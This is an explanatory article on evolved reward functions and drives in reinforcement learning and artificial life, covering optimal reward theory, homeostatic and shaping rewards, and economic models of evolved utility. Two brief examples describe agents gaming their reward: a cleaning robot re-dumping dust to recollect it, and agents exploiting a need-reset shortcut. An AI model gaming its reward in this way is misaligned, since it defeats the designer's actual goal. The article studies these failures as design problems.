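# Evolved reward functions and drives in artificial life and reinforcement learning

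## Rewards, drives and evolutionary search: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and in most applications a person writes the rule that produces it, called the reward function. In the neighbouring field of artificial life, researchers build simulated populations that reproduce, vary and die out. Researchers working across the two fields have used evolutionary processes to find the reward function, or a less strictly defined internal drive that serves the same purpose. Their experiments bear on the practical question of how to get good behaviour from a learning machine and on an older question in psychology and biology about where motives come from.

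### The learning agent

At each step, a robot vacuum cleaner receives an observation, made up of readings from its dirt sensor, bumper and battery gauge. It then performs an action by rolling forward, turning or docking at the charger. Its policy is the rule that links observations to actions, and learning changes that rule during the robot's lifetime. A reward function turns what the robot senses or does into a number at every step, perhaps +1 for each gram of dust and −5 for a flat battery.

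The agent learns to increase the total of these numbers, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the total is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a gram of dust collected ten steps from now counts about as much as a third of a gram collected now.

Because the total includes future rewards, the robot also needs a value function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. A clean hallway gives no reward, but it has a high value if it leads to a dusty bedroom. The reward function is built in at the factory, but the robot has to estimate values from experience.

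A reward function doesn't specify which actions are correct, which makes it convenient to write but easy to get wrong. A cleaning robot that earns a point per gram of dust it collects could empty its bin on the carpet and collect the same dust again. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes the usual remedy as informal trial and error. The designer watches what the agent learns, adjusts the reward and runs the learning again, a cycle that evolutionary search automates.

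### Primary and secondary reward, intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Psychologists distinguished primary from secondary rewards long before anyone trained robots. A primary reward works from birth, while a secondary reward becomes rewarding during life because it has come to predict a primary one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat a learning agent's reward function as the source of primary reward and its value function, which is a learned prediction, as the source of secondary reward. For the vacuum cleaner, dust is a primary reward and the sight of the hallway becomes a secondary one.

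Motivation can also be divided into extrinsic motivation, which comes from the consequences of an activity, and intrinsic motivation, which makes us do something "for its own sake", as Barto, Singh and Lewis put it in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward.

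An animal's own brain generates all of its reward signals, so Barto and his co-authors reject the idea that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside. The causes of reward can't be cleanly divided into external and internal either. The reward of eating depends on both food outside the animal and hunger inside it, and the reward of solving a puzzle depends on there being a puzzle to solve.

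Another tempting idea is that intrinsic motivation is just secondary reward, so that monkeys like puzzles because handling things once led to food. The experimental record goes against it. Children explore very soon after birth, before exploration could have been paired often with food or comfort. Hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. A secondary reward also fades unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore keeps its force without any such renewal. Singh and colleagues therefore class intrinsic rewards as primary, built in by evolution because exploring and playing helped ancestors to reproduce. (They go on to argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree.)

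An engineer can build in something similar. Barto and his co-authors cite the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an agent when its predictions of the world improve. If a vacuum cleaner were instead rewarded whenever its predictions were correct, it could do very well by facing a wall, because the view would be easy to predict.

### Hull's drive, and a reward made from it

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, gave the most systematic statement of the idea that motives come from bodily needs. In his theory, a need such as lack of food produces a drive, which energises behaviour, and whatever behaviour reduces the need becomes more likely in future. Hull stated this as a law of primary reinforcement in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a list he completed in 1949. If a response to a stimulus coincides with a fall in the sensory signals of a need, the stimulus becomes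 more likely to evoke that response again. Under a corollary on secondary reinforcement, a neutral stimulus that regularly occurs close to a reinforcing event becomes reinforcing itself.

Hull wrote an equation in which the strength of a learned response is the product of five factors, including drive, habit strength and the amount of food on offer, so even a strong habit produces no behaviour when drive is zero. In his account, hunger peaks at about 59 hours without food, then declines as starvation weakens the animal, and at around 100 hours it is too weak to trigger a response.

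The theory failed as a complete account of motivation, partly because of the exploration experiments. Animals also eat tasty food that meets no bodily need, and animals lacking nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. The idea that drive energises all behaviour failed too. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, hunger and thirst favour particular systems of behaviour rather than stirring up activity at random. They affect a trained action only if the animal has had a chance to learn what the food or water is worth in that state.

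What survived, at least among people who build agents, is the link between reward and the reduction of a deficit. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give it an exact form. They describe the body by a list of regulated variables, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal value or setpoint. The drive $D$ is the distance of the present state from the setpoints, and the reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

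$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a single variable, battery charge, with a setpoint of 100. We define its drive as 100 minus the current charge.

- Charge rises from 40 to 55, so the drive falls from 60 to 45 and the reward is 60 − 45 = +15.
- Charge falls from 55 to 50, so the drive rises from 45 to 50 and the reward is 45 − 50 = −5.

The same outcome can therefore be good or bad depending on the agent's condition. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the one-variable version to salt, where an animal already at its setpoint gets a negative reward for consuming more. Keramati and Gutkin also allow the distance to be non-linear, which accounts for food being more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the robot's drive is the square of the missing points, a recharge from 40 to 50 earns 3,600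 − 2,500 = 1,100, while one from 80 to 90 earns 400 − 100 = 300.

Their main theorem is that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can, provided that it discounts the future. For an agent that acts in separate steps the reason fits on one line:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The agent cannot control the starting drive $D_0$, so it can raise the left side only by lowering the discounted sum of drives on the right. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A robot that nearly drained its battery and then recharged would therefore score the same as one that stayed near full throughout.

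A need is different from a drive. The robot needs charge in the sense that it stops working without it, even if it has no battery gauge and nothing in it responds to low charge. A drive is an internal state or weighting that steadily pushes the agent towards some outcomes. It can work through a reward function, as in the formula, but it doesn't have to. Sutton and Barto imagine a vacuum cleaner that learns to predict whether its battery will run out before it gets back to the charger. A built-in reflex sends it home as soon as that prediction rises above zero. The vacuum cleaner therefore has a drive to recharge, even though it gets no reward for recharging.

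### Evolution around a learner

A drive's setpoint, the shape of its curve and the weight of charge against dust must all be set. An engineer can choose these numbers, or they can evolve. Evolution requires that offspring receive a copy of their parents' numbers (inheritance), that the copying introduces small random changes (mutation), and that some individuals leave more offspring than others (selection). Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, describe the standard computer version, the genetic algorithm. It starts with a random population of genomes, which are coded solutions to a problem, and repeatedly replaces poor ones with altered copies of good ones. Many versions add crossover, which combines sections from two parents into a new genome.

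Suppose a factory builds fifty robot vacuum cleaners. Each has a genome of four numbers, which set its reward for dust, charge, reaching new parts of the floor and bumping into furniture. All start with the same untrained policy. Each spends a month in a flat and learns from its own rewards. The factory then measures how clean each floor is, keeps the genomes of the ten best robots, and builds fifty new robots from mutated copies.

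This process has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the month of learning, the reward stays fixed and the policy changes. The outer loop runs across generations and changes the reward. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) describe the whole family of methods this way in their survey, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The outer loop keeps or discards robots, and so their reward functions, according to their fitness. Fitness is measured over a whole lifetime, and the robot itself may have no way to sense it. The nesting also takes a lot of learning time, since a hundred generations of fifty robots means five thousand months of learning.

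In this example, the new robots inherit the reward numbers but none of the cleaning skill. Bai and colleagues call methods that restart learning in each generation Darwinian, and point out that they throw away knowledge. Lamarckian methods pass on what the parent learned. In population-based training, for instance, the weaker of two learners copies the stronger one's trained network and settings, then perturbs the settings. This saves time but makes it harder to judge the rewards, because an inherited skill may explain a descendant's success.

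The outer loop can evolve things other than rewards. It can set the behaviour directly by evolving the weights of the network that chooses actions, as much of the early work covered by Bai and colleagues did. It can also set how the agent learns. One study in their survey evolved two learning settings for agents hunting for food: the learning rate, which fixes how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and a "temperature", which controls how often the agent tries an action other than the one it currently rates highest. Some searches evolve several things together, as when Elfwing and colleagues, using the same kind of food task, evolved learning settings along with the weights of an extra reward meant to speed up learning.

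The difference between evolving a behavior, a reward and a learning rate becomes clear when a robot's charger is moved to another room. A robot with an evolved fixed route will keep driving to the old location. A robot with an evolved reward for charge will also go there at first, but will then learn the new location. An evolved learning rate affects how quickly a robot relearns, but not what it learns to obtain. When one search has altered all three, a good final score is weak evidence that the search found a good reward.

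### Two kinds of selection

The factory ranked its robots by how clean the floor was. This is a stated fitness function, a score written down by an experimenter that determines which candidates continue. It is still the usual arrangement. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model writes candidate reward functions for simulated robots, including pairs of robot hands. Each candidate is used to train a policy, and its score is how well that policy performs the task. A pool of fixed size holds the best reward functions so far, and a new one replaces the worst member only if it scores higher. The language model's rewriting replaces random mutation, but selection works in the classic way.

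Now suppose that nobody measures the floors. The robots live in a closed building with a few chargers. Any robot that runs out of charge stays where it stops, and any robot that stores enough charge builds a slightly imperfect copy of itself. Reward functions that lead robots to the chargers will become common through selection by birth and death, without anyone ranking them. Channon and Damper trace the contrast to Norman Packard, who in 1989 distinguished evolution under a specified fitness function from evolution that results from the workings of the system itself. Some artificial worlds of this type have no reward signal at all.

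Channon and Damper believe that only selection by birth and death can keep producing new and more complex behaviour, since a written score can select only for what it specifies. They cite Zaera, Cliff and Bruten, who tried and failed to evolve schooling in simulated fish, and concluded that writing a score that captures schooling can be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand. Channon and Damper concede that searches with a written score find solutions their designers had not foreseen. The argument against written scores is strongest where nobody can say in advance what good behaviour looks like, and has little force for a machine like a vacuum cleaner, whose task is easy to specify.

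Many systems fall between the two. Channon and Damper describe a 1987 world by Sannier and Goodman in which each creature had a "strength" that rose when it ate and fell with every time step. A creature reproduced when its strength rose above one threshold and died when it fell below another. Food grew on two farms with opposite seasons, and over-grazing or neglect lowered a farm's yield. Two ways of life evolved: farmers, which stayed on one farm, and nomads, which circled the world to reach each farm in its summer. Farmers could survive alone, but nomads depended on farmers to keep the land productive between visits. The programmers had written the thresholds and the seasons, but not either way of life. *Natural Selection*, a page on the website of the artificial-life researcher Tom Ray, uses the label "partial natural selection" for a contest between virtual creatures over a block, in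 which the scoring rule is fixed but what it takes to win depends on the opponents.

In all of these set-ups, a person designed at least the rules of the world. The set-ups differ in how much of the drive's content that person decided.

### Evolved and engineered drives

An agent's drives can be engineered, with content written by a person, or evolved, with content produced by variation and selection. Does it matter in principle which kind the agent has?

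Two robot vacuum cleaners with the same four reward numbers, learning method and flat will behave identically if they meet the same chance events, even if an engineer chose one robot's numbers and the other inherited them after a thousand generations of evolution. The origin of the numbers could still matter in another way, perhaps because evolution tends to produce drives that people would not have written, or that hold up better in unfamiliar conditions.

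That possibility can be tested, and early results are mixed. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a search over innate drives with four needs, each tied to a generic event in a grid world, such as seeing a new view or picking up an object. On a task not used in the search, the drives it found beat all three registered comparison conditions. Agents with these drives still solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents given a reference reward whose events a person had tied to that task solved it in all 20. The researchers then added a free action that reset the agent's needs, and learning collapsed. In their earlier work, a hand-designed satiation reward had failed because of the same kind of shortcut, so on this evidence, drives found by search are no better protected than hand-designed ones.

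The other possibility is that the two identical robots differ in what their drives are for, or in whether the drives are the robots' own. A thousand generations of selection might give a number a purpose that the same number lacks when an engineer types it in. Comparing the robots' scores could not show this difference, because the scores would be equal. Whether the difference exists depends on what purposes are and how things come to have them.

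## Why the best reward is usually not fitness itself

Computer scientists and economists have both concluded that a learner with limited abilities usually achieves higher fitness if it wants things other than fitness itself. Selection can therefore favour drives that differ from the measure it selects for, whereas an engineer who wants clean floors would naturally reward a robot for clean floors. Animals, for example, want food, warmth, sex and play, and none has a gauge that shows how many descendants it will leave.

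### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the question an exact form. They hold everything about an agent fixed except its reward function, and ask which reward function would make that agent fittest on average. A year later Singh and colleagues wrote the definition as a formula:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

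It is easiest to read from right to left, with the factory's vacuum cleaners in mind.

- $h$ is a history, the complete record of one robot's observations and actions over its lifetime.
- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime, a single number such as how clean the floor was.
- $A$ is the agent, meaning the robot's sensors, learning method and settings. $A(r_A)$ is the same agent learning from the reward function $r_A$.
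- $E$ is an environment, here one flat, and $\langle A(r_A), E\rangle$ is the robot's life in it. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", because the same robot in the same flat can have many different histories.
- $P$ is the distribution of environments, or how likely the robot is to end up in each flat.
- The two symbols $\mathbb{E}$ are averages. The inner one runs over the histories possible in one flat and the outer one over flats.
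- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, $\arg\max$ picks the member with the highest average, and $r_A^*$ is the winner, the optimal reward function.

The robot's discount factor is part of $A$, not $F$, so a robot that heavily discounts next week's reward can still be evaluated by a fitness function that weights every week equally. The formula also doesn't specify how to search for the best reward function, which could be found by mutation and selection or by trying every candidate in turn.

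The fitness-based reward gives the agent each increment of fitness as it accrues, so the rewards over a lifetime add up to $F(h)$. Singh and colleagues require the set of candidate reward functions, $\mathcal{R}_A$, to contain it. The optimal reward function is the one that scores highest in this set, so it can never do worse than the fitness-based reward. This result is trivial, because the same holds for every other reward function in the set. The interesting question is when the optimal reward function does strictly better.

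The guarantee also holds only on average, so the fitness-based reward may still do better in a particular flat. And it applies only to the true optimum, which Singh and colleagues don't claim to have found in their experiments with simulated food boxes and foraging birds. A search that tries each candidate in only a few flats can easily select a reward that scored well by luck over a better one.

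### An agent that looks one step ahead

A small example shows how the fitness-based reward can lead to less fitness than another reward. An agent's fitness is the amount of food it eats, and it is always at either a closed box or an open one. If the box is closed, the agent can wait or open it. If the box is open, the agent can eat, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent at a closed box with fresh food inside, or it can open a second box, which shuts the first. Opening any box gives a bonus reward $b$. The agent takes the action with the higher immediate reward and picks at random when two actions tie.

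| Bonus $b$ | At a closed box | At an open box | Food per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Waits | Eats | 0 |
| Exactly 0 | Waits or opens at random | Eats | 1/3 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Opens | Eats | 1/2 |
| Above 1 | Opens | Opens another | 0 |

When the bonus $b$ is 0, the agent's reward is only its fitness. Waiting and opening a box then both have no value to the agent, so it takes two steps on average to open a box and a third to eat. When $b$ is 0.5, it opens the box immediately and eats every second step, which is as often as this world allows. When $b$ is 2, it keeps opening boxes instead of eating, and starves.

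Any bonus between 0 and 1 for opening a box is as good as any other. Agents with bonuses of 0.01 and 0.99 behave identically, although the second bonus is 99 times as large. So the size of an optimal reward can be a poor guide to how much the rewarded act contributes to fitness.

If the agent instead looks two steps ahead and counts a reward on the second step at 0.9 of its value, it opens the box even with no bonus, because it can foresee the meal. It then eats every second step, and would do the same for any $b$ between −0.9 and 1. A penalty of 0.5 for opening a box therefore does this agent no harm, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would never open a box and would starve. The best reward in this world depends on which agent uses it.

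The range of good rewards can also be much narrower. In one of the 2009 experiments, agents in a grid gained fitness only by eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions that depended on hunger and thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and the best results came from a penalty of just 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more often, but made drinking so attractive that the agents ate too little.

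### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, built a general claim on this dependence. They replaced evolution with a designer who has a goal and chooses an agent's reward. Designers usually use the same reward function to judge the agent and to guide its learning. Sorg and colleagues argue that a designer should use separate functions whenever the agent is bounded, meaning that limits on its planning, memory or learning keep it from the best possible behaviour.

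A reward that differs from the designer's goal can help only by making up for some limit of the agent. An unbounded agent could follow any rule for turning its history into actions, including the best one, so it could do as well as possible with the designer's goal as its reward.

In their first experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan. The bird hunted for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors, and each time it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird could always see the worm, but it could be eight steps away. To the reward for eating, they added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same situation, and they searched for the best weighting of the two at each planning depth.

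The bonus made no difference to a bird that did no planning, because that bird acted at random under any reward. It also didn't help a bird that could plan eight steps or more. At planning depths in between, it helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limits, with the largest benefit somewhere in the middle.

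The best reward function can also include an aversion. In another experiment, the worm alternated between two corners of a grid with a dark room in the middle. The room covered two squares that the bird's location sensor could not distinguish. When the bird was rewarded only for eating worms, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its learned model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward function in the search heavily penalised situations in which the bird predicted badly. With that reward, the bird took the long way around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 achieved by the best possible route around it.

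Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), likens this kind of penalty to anxiety. The penalty is nearly the opposite of the curiosity that Schmidhuber proposed, and it suits this bird because its sensor could never tell the two squares apart, however much experience the bird had.

These results are weaker evidence about evolution than about design, because the researchers chose the ingredients of each reward with the bird's weakness in mind and the search only had to weight them. The experiments show that a helpful reward exists, but not that blind variation would produce a measure of prediction error. However, the weights did not need to be exact, since rounded ones worked almost as well, both in the dark room and in a second world where a fan blew the bird off course.

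Improving the agent itself is sometimes harder than improving its reward. On a standard test called Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line, Sorg and colleagues found that improving the reward could help more than adjusting how finely the agent divided up the arm's positions. Designers of planning programs can also compensate for short foresight by estimating how promising each situation at the end of the lookahead is. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) reports that in many such programs, some reward function can reproduce the effect of any such estimate, but the reverse isn't true.

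### Shaping rewards

Engineers had been adding extra rewards to speed up learning long before anyone posed the optimal reward problem. They call these shaping rewards, and they worry about changing the task by accident. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that is always safe. The engineer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

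$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. Each potential that the agent collects on entering a state is taken back when it leaves. Over an endless life, the discounted extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Since this total is the same whatever the agent does, the best policy stays the best.

Suppose that in the box example an open box has a potential of 0.5, a closed one has 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Opening a closed box then gives a reward of 0.45, eating gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and moving from one open box to another gives −0.05. The agent that looks one step ahead opens the box and eats, just as it did with a suitable bonus. If the potential of an open box is 2, however, eating gives −1 and switching boxes gives −0.2, so the same agent switches forever and starves. An agent that plans over its whole future would eat every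 second step in both cases. The guarantee covers the best policy, which a bounded agent may not find.

The flat bonus $b$ doesn't have this safe form, because the agent keeps the bonus after the box has shut. If the bonus is large enough, the agent will open boxes for the bonus alone. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaping to added rewards that are not based on potentials. They also proved that any such reward can change which policy is best, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

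We know more about the box world, and any $b$ between −0.9 and 1 is harmless there to an agent that plans far enough ahead. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem in this direction by working out all the changes that leave the best policies of a given task intact.

Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward is almost a potential-based shaping reward, which would leave the optimal policy unchanged, with minus the drive as the potential. The only difference is an extra penalty of $(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$ at every step, where $D$ is the drive and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This penalty gives the agent a lasting reason to stay near its setpoints.

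Shaping gives no lasting reason for the best reward to differ from fitness. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that has no extra reward but starts with its value estimates set according to the potentials. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start that fades as experience overwrites those initial estimates.

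Singh and colleagues see two reasons why evolved rewards need to differ from shaping rewards. First, an animal's interest in exploring doesn't fade as the head start from shaping does. Second, a guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged helps little if the agent will die, or run out of planning depth, before it finds that policy. A bird that can't see the worm has to keep exploring all its life, which requires a permanent change in what it wants. Shaping can sometimes be all a bounded agent needs, as the box example shows, but Sorg found that even the best shaping reward falls short for some agents and environments.

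### Evolved utility in economics

Economists use the word "utility" for the number that a person's choices maximise, so it corresponds to reward. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people have utility for anything except successful descendants. In their model, a person makes a single decision to accept or reject an option, such as eating some food that is risky to get. "Success" means living long enough to reproduce, and it has probability $p$ if the person accepts and $q$ if not. The true advantage of accepting is $\Delta = p - q$, but the person sees only noisy signals and uses them to form an estimate $\delta$.

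Success has a utility of 1 and the act of accepting has a utility of $y$, so the person accepts when $y + \delta > 0$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the fittest value of $y$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

The person should feel undecided exactly when accepting makes no difference on average. If the person's estimates are right in the close cases, the best $y$ is zero and utility for success alone is enough. Otherwise, a liking or dislike for the act itself corrects the error in those estimates.

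Only the errors in close cases count, so selection can make a person keener to accept even if they typically overestimate the advantage. Suppose that when a person estimates the advantage at $t$, the true advantage averages $0.1 + 0.5t$. A typical estimate of 0.4 is then too optimistic, because the true average is 0.3. But the true average reaches zero when the estimate is −0.2, so the best $y$ is +0.2, a push towards accepting.

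If the person's estimates contained less information, so that the 0.5 fell to 0.1, the best $y$ would rise to 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, since we are unlikely ever to have good evidence that we shouldn't blink.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person who understands the world perfectly does strictly worse with any liking for intermediate acts, whereas a far-sighted agent in the box world could do well with a wide range of bonuses. The results are compatible. Estimates in the model can vary continuously, so even a small $y$ causes the wrong choice in some close decisions. The box agent faces only two decisions, and neither is close once the agent can plan far enough ahead.

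Samuelson and Swinkels think evolution can adjust a person's tastes much more easily than it can improve their beliefs. A mutation can make someone like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A would be much harder. They also show that if one rule for forming estimates has to serve many kinds of situation, no rule will generally remove the need for such tastes.

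Utility can even depend on things that have no effect on fitness. A person may judge the dangers of a hunting trip better than the danger of next year's famine. It then helps if leaving visible food uneaten feels bad, because that feeling outweighs the person's doubts about eating without changing their judgement about hunting. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people put cashews away before dinner.

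In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) start from a different limit. In their model, happiness has a fixed maximum and minimum, and a person can't distinguish options whose expected happiness differs by less than a small amount. Any happiness function that rises with success would lead to the same choices if perception weren't limited in this way, but Rayo and Becker prove that under this limit the best function is a single step, low below a threshold and high above it.

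A forager is choosing between a tree that yields 10 fruits on average and one that yields 11, with a typical variation of 2 either way. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at a hundred, the trees differ by 0.01 in expected happiness. If it jumps from 0 to 1 at 10.5 fruits, they differ by about 0.2, which is much easier to notice. The threshold has to be near what the forager can achieve, so it should move as circumstances change. Rayo and Becker derive from this our habits of getting used to good fortune and comparing ourselves with our peers.

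A moving threshold can also distort people's choices about the future if they foresee the adjustment. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that evolution may have reduced this distortion by separating the utility that drives a choice from the utility a person experiences afterwards.

The simplest reason offspring make a poor reward is that there are so few of them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine two ways of life. The first produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while the second has these chances reversed. Someone who tries each once and keeps whichever produced more, tossing a coin after a tie, will settle on the worse one a third of the time. Someone born with a taste for the better one, shaped by the results of thousands of ancestors, never makes that mistake.

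### Are intrinsic and extrinsic reward different in kind?

Singh and colleagues also use the optimal reward problem to argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. In their 2010 paper, rewards are extrinsic if their connection to evolutionary success is immediate and direct, and intrinsic if it is distant. Sex is more directly connected to evolutionary success than childhood play, but both only predict it. Barto and colleagues add that the connection can also vary in complexity.

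In the box example, the agent adds up the reward of 1 for eating and the bonus for opening. Nothing in its learning would mark one as a means and the other as an end, and the same search could set both values.

It is more doubtful that distance from fitness separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Drinking in the thirst experiment and opening a box in the food-box experiment both earned no fitness and mattered only because they made eating possible. Yet Singh and colleagues describe the reward for water as extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes as intrinsic. If anything, opening a box is closer to the goal, since the agent must eat on the next step. The labels seem to follow the more familiar distinction between bodily needs, such as thirst, and behavior that looks like play, such as opening boxes.

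A reward's distance from fitness also depends on how the experimenter defines fitness. Singh and colleagues count each meal as a unit of fitness but note that they could equally have counted births. Eating would then have been further from fitness on the continuum, with no change in the agent.

Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards can be sharply distinguished if we define them by role. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) uses "extrinsic" for the reward that measures success at the task and "intrinsic" for whatever reward the agent learns from in order to do well by that measure. By this definition, the box agent's whole reward function is intrinsic, including the reward of 1 for eating. This distinction is useful for engineers, but it differs from the one psychologists had in mind when they watched monkeys solve puzzles.

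The claim holds up well if it means only that nothing in the mathematics of reward separates the two kinds. It is less convincing as an account of what "for its own sake" means, because a reward for better predictions concerns the agent's knowledge, while a reward for water concerns its body. That difference would remain even if both rewards were equally far from fitness.

### What a theory of optima leaves out

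A population may never reach the best reward among the available options. Suppose that a population of one-step agents in the box world starts with a bonus of $b = -0.5$. They all starve, and so does a mutant with a bonus of −0.3. Selection cannot favor any mutant until a single mutation raises $b$ to zero or above. Samuelson and Swinkels avoid this difficulty by assuming that better estimates go with better prospects, which ensures that small improvements lead to the best $y$. Rayo and Becker also note that evolution can get stuck at a local peak, though their model has only one peak. They study the end point of evolution in a fixed ancestral environment, not the path to it.

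Bigger mutations don't necessarily solve the problem. In the model in *Kludged* (Ely, 2011), improvements tend to be kludges, patches that compensate for a basic flaw without removing it. Behaviour can therefore stay below the optimum forever, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep arising. An evolved reward that makes up for short foresight seems very similar to such a patch. It may be the best reward for that agent and also reduce the pressure to evolve a better planner.

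The optimal reward problem hides this possibility because it holds the agent fixed while the reward varies, whereas in real evolution both change. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) made a related complaint about biologists who divide an organism into separate traits and tell an adaptive story about each. Such stories are easy to tell about reward functions. Given any odd preference, a theorist with enough freedom to choose can probably find a limit that it would compensate for. The story becomes testable only if someone measures the limit independently, or changes it and checks whether the best reward changes too, as Sorg and colleagues did with planning depth.

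Inferring fitness from behaviour is no easier. In *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness* (2015), Teichmann, Alonso and Broom calculate what prey must be worth to a predator by assuming that predator and prey have reached a stable balance. They acknowledge that their results do not hold where populations swing widely. Even in a stable population, a one-step agent with a bonus of 0.7 would do exactly as well as one with a bonus of 0.2, so selection alone could not explain why an agent's descendants had one value rather than the other.

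## Searching for rewards with a stated fitness function

The most direct way to look for the optimal reward function is to try many candidates on the same kind of learner and keep those whose learners score well. In 2010, Singh and colleagues did this almost exhaustively in two small worlds. Other researchers evolved the rewards, sometimes in real robots.

### Playing with empty boxes

The first of the two worlds was a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two of the four corners each held a box, and the boxes stayed there for an agent's whole life. A closed box held food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step, after which it held food again. Each meal left the agent full for one step and added one to its fitness.

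The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects its estimates as it goes. Its reward depended on whether it was hungry and on the state of the boxes, but not on its location. This left seven cases, and Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 ways of assigning them rewards between −1 and 1. They tested each reward function with a range of learning and exploration rates and kept the best result, so that unsuitable settings wouldn't make a reward function score badly.

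They ran the search twice. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so it could gain no fitness at all before step 10,000. The best reward functions were:

| Situation | Food all through life | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, other box open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
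| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food was always available, the best reward function gave a hungry agent a positive reward for opening a box. When food became available late, the best function gave −0.01 for each step when the agent was hungry and a box was half-open, and −0.05 for every other step when it was hungry. This is still an incentive to open boxes, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour.

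An agent with this second reward function spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. It learned the way to both of them, and once food appeared it ate at a nearly constant rate. The best fitness-based reward function gave a reward of −0.01 for every hungry step, regardless of the state of the boxes. An agent with that function could not change its reward during its first 10,000 steps, so it had to learn what the boxes were for after the food appeared.

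Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box for it to close. Running was better because Singh and colleagues had set the chance of closing so that a box took ten steps to close on average, longer than the average trip between boxes. Agents with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat enough.

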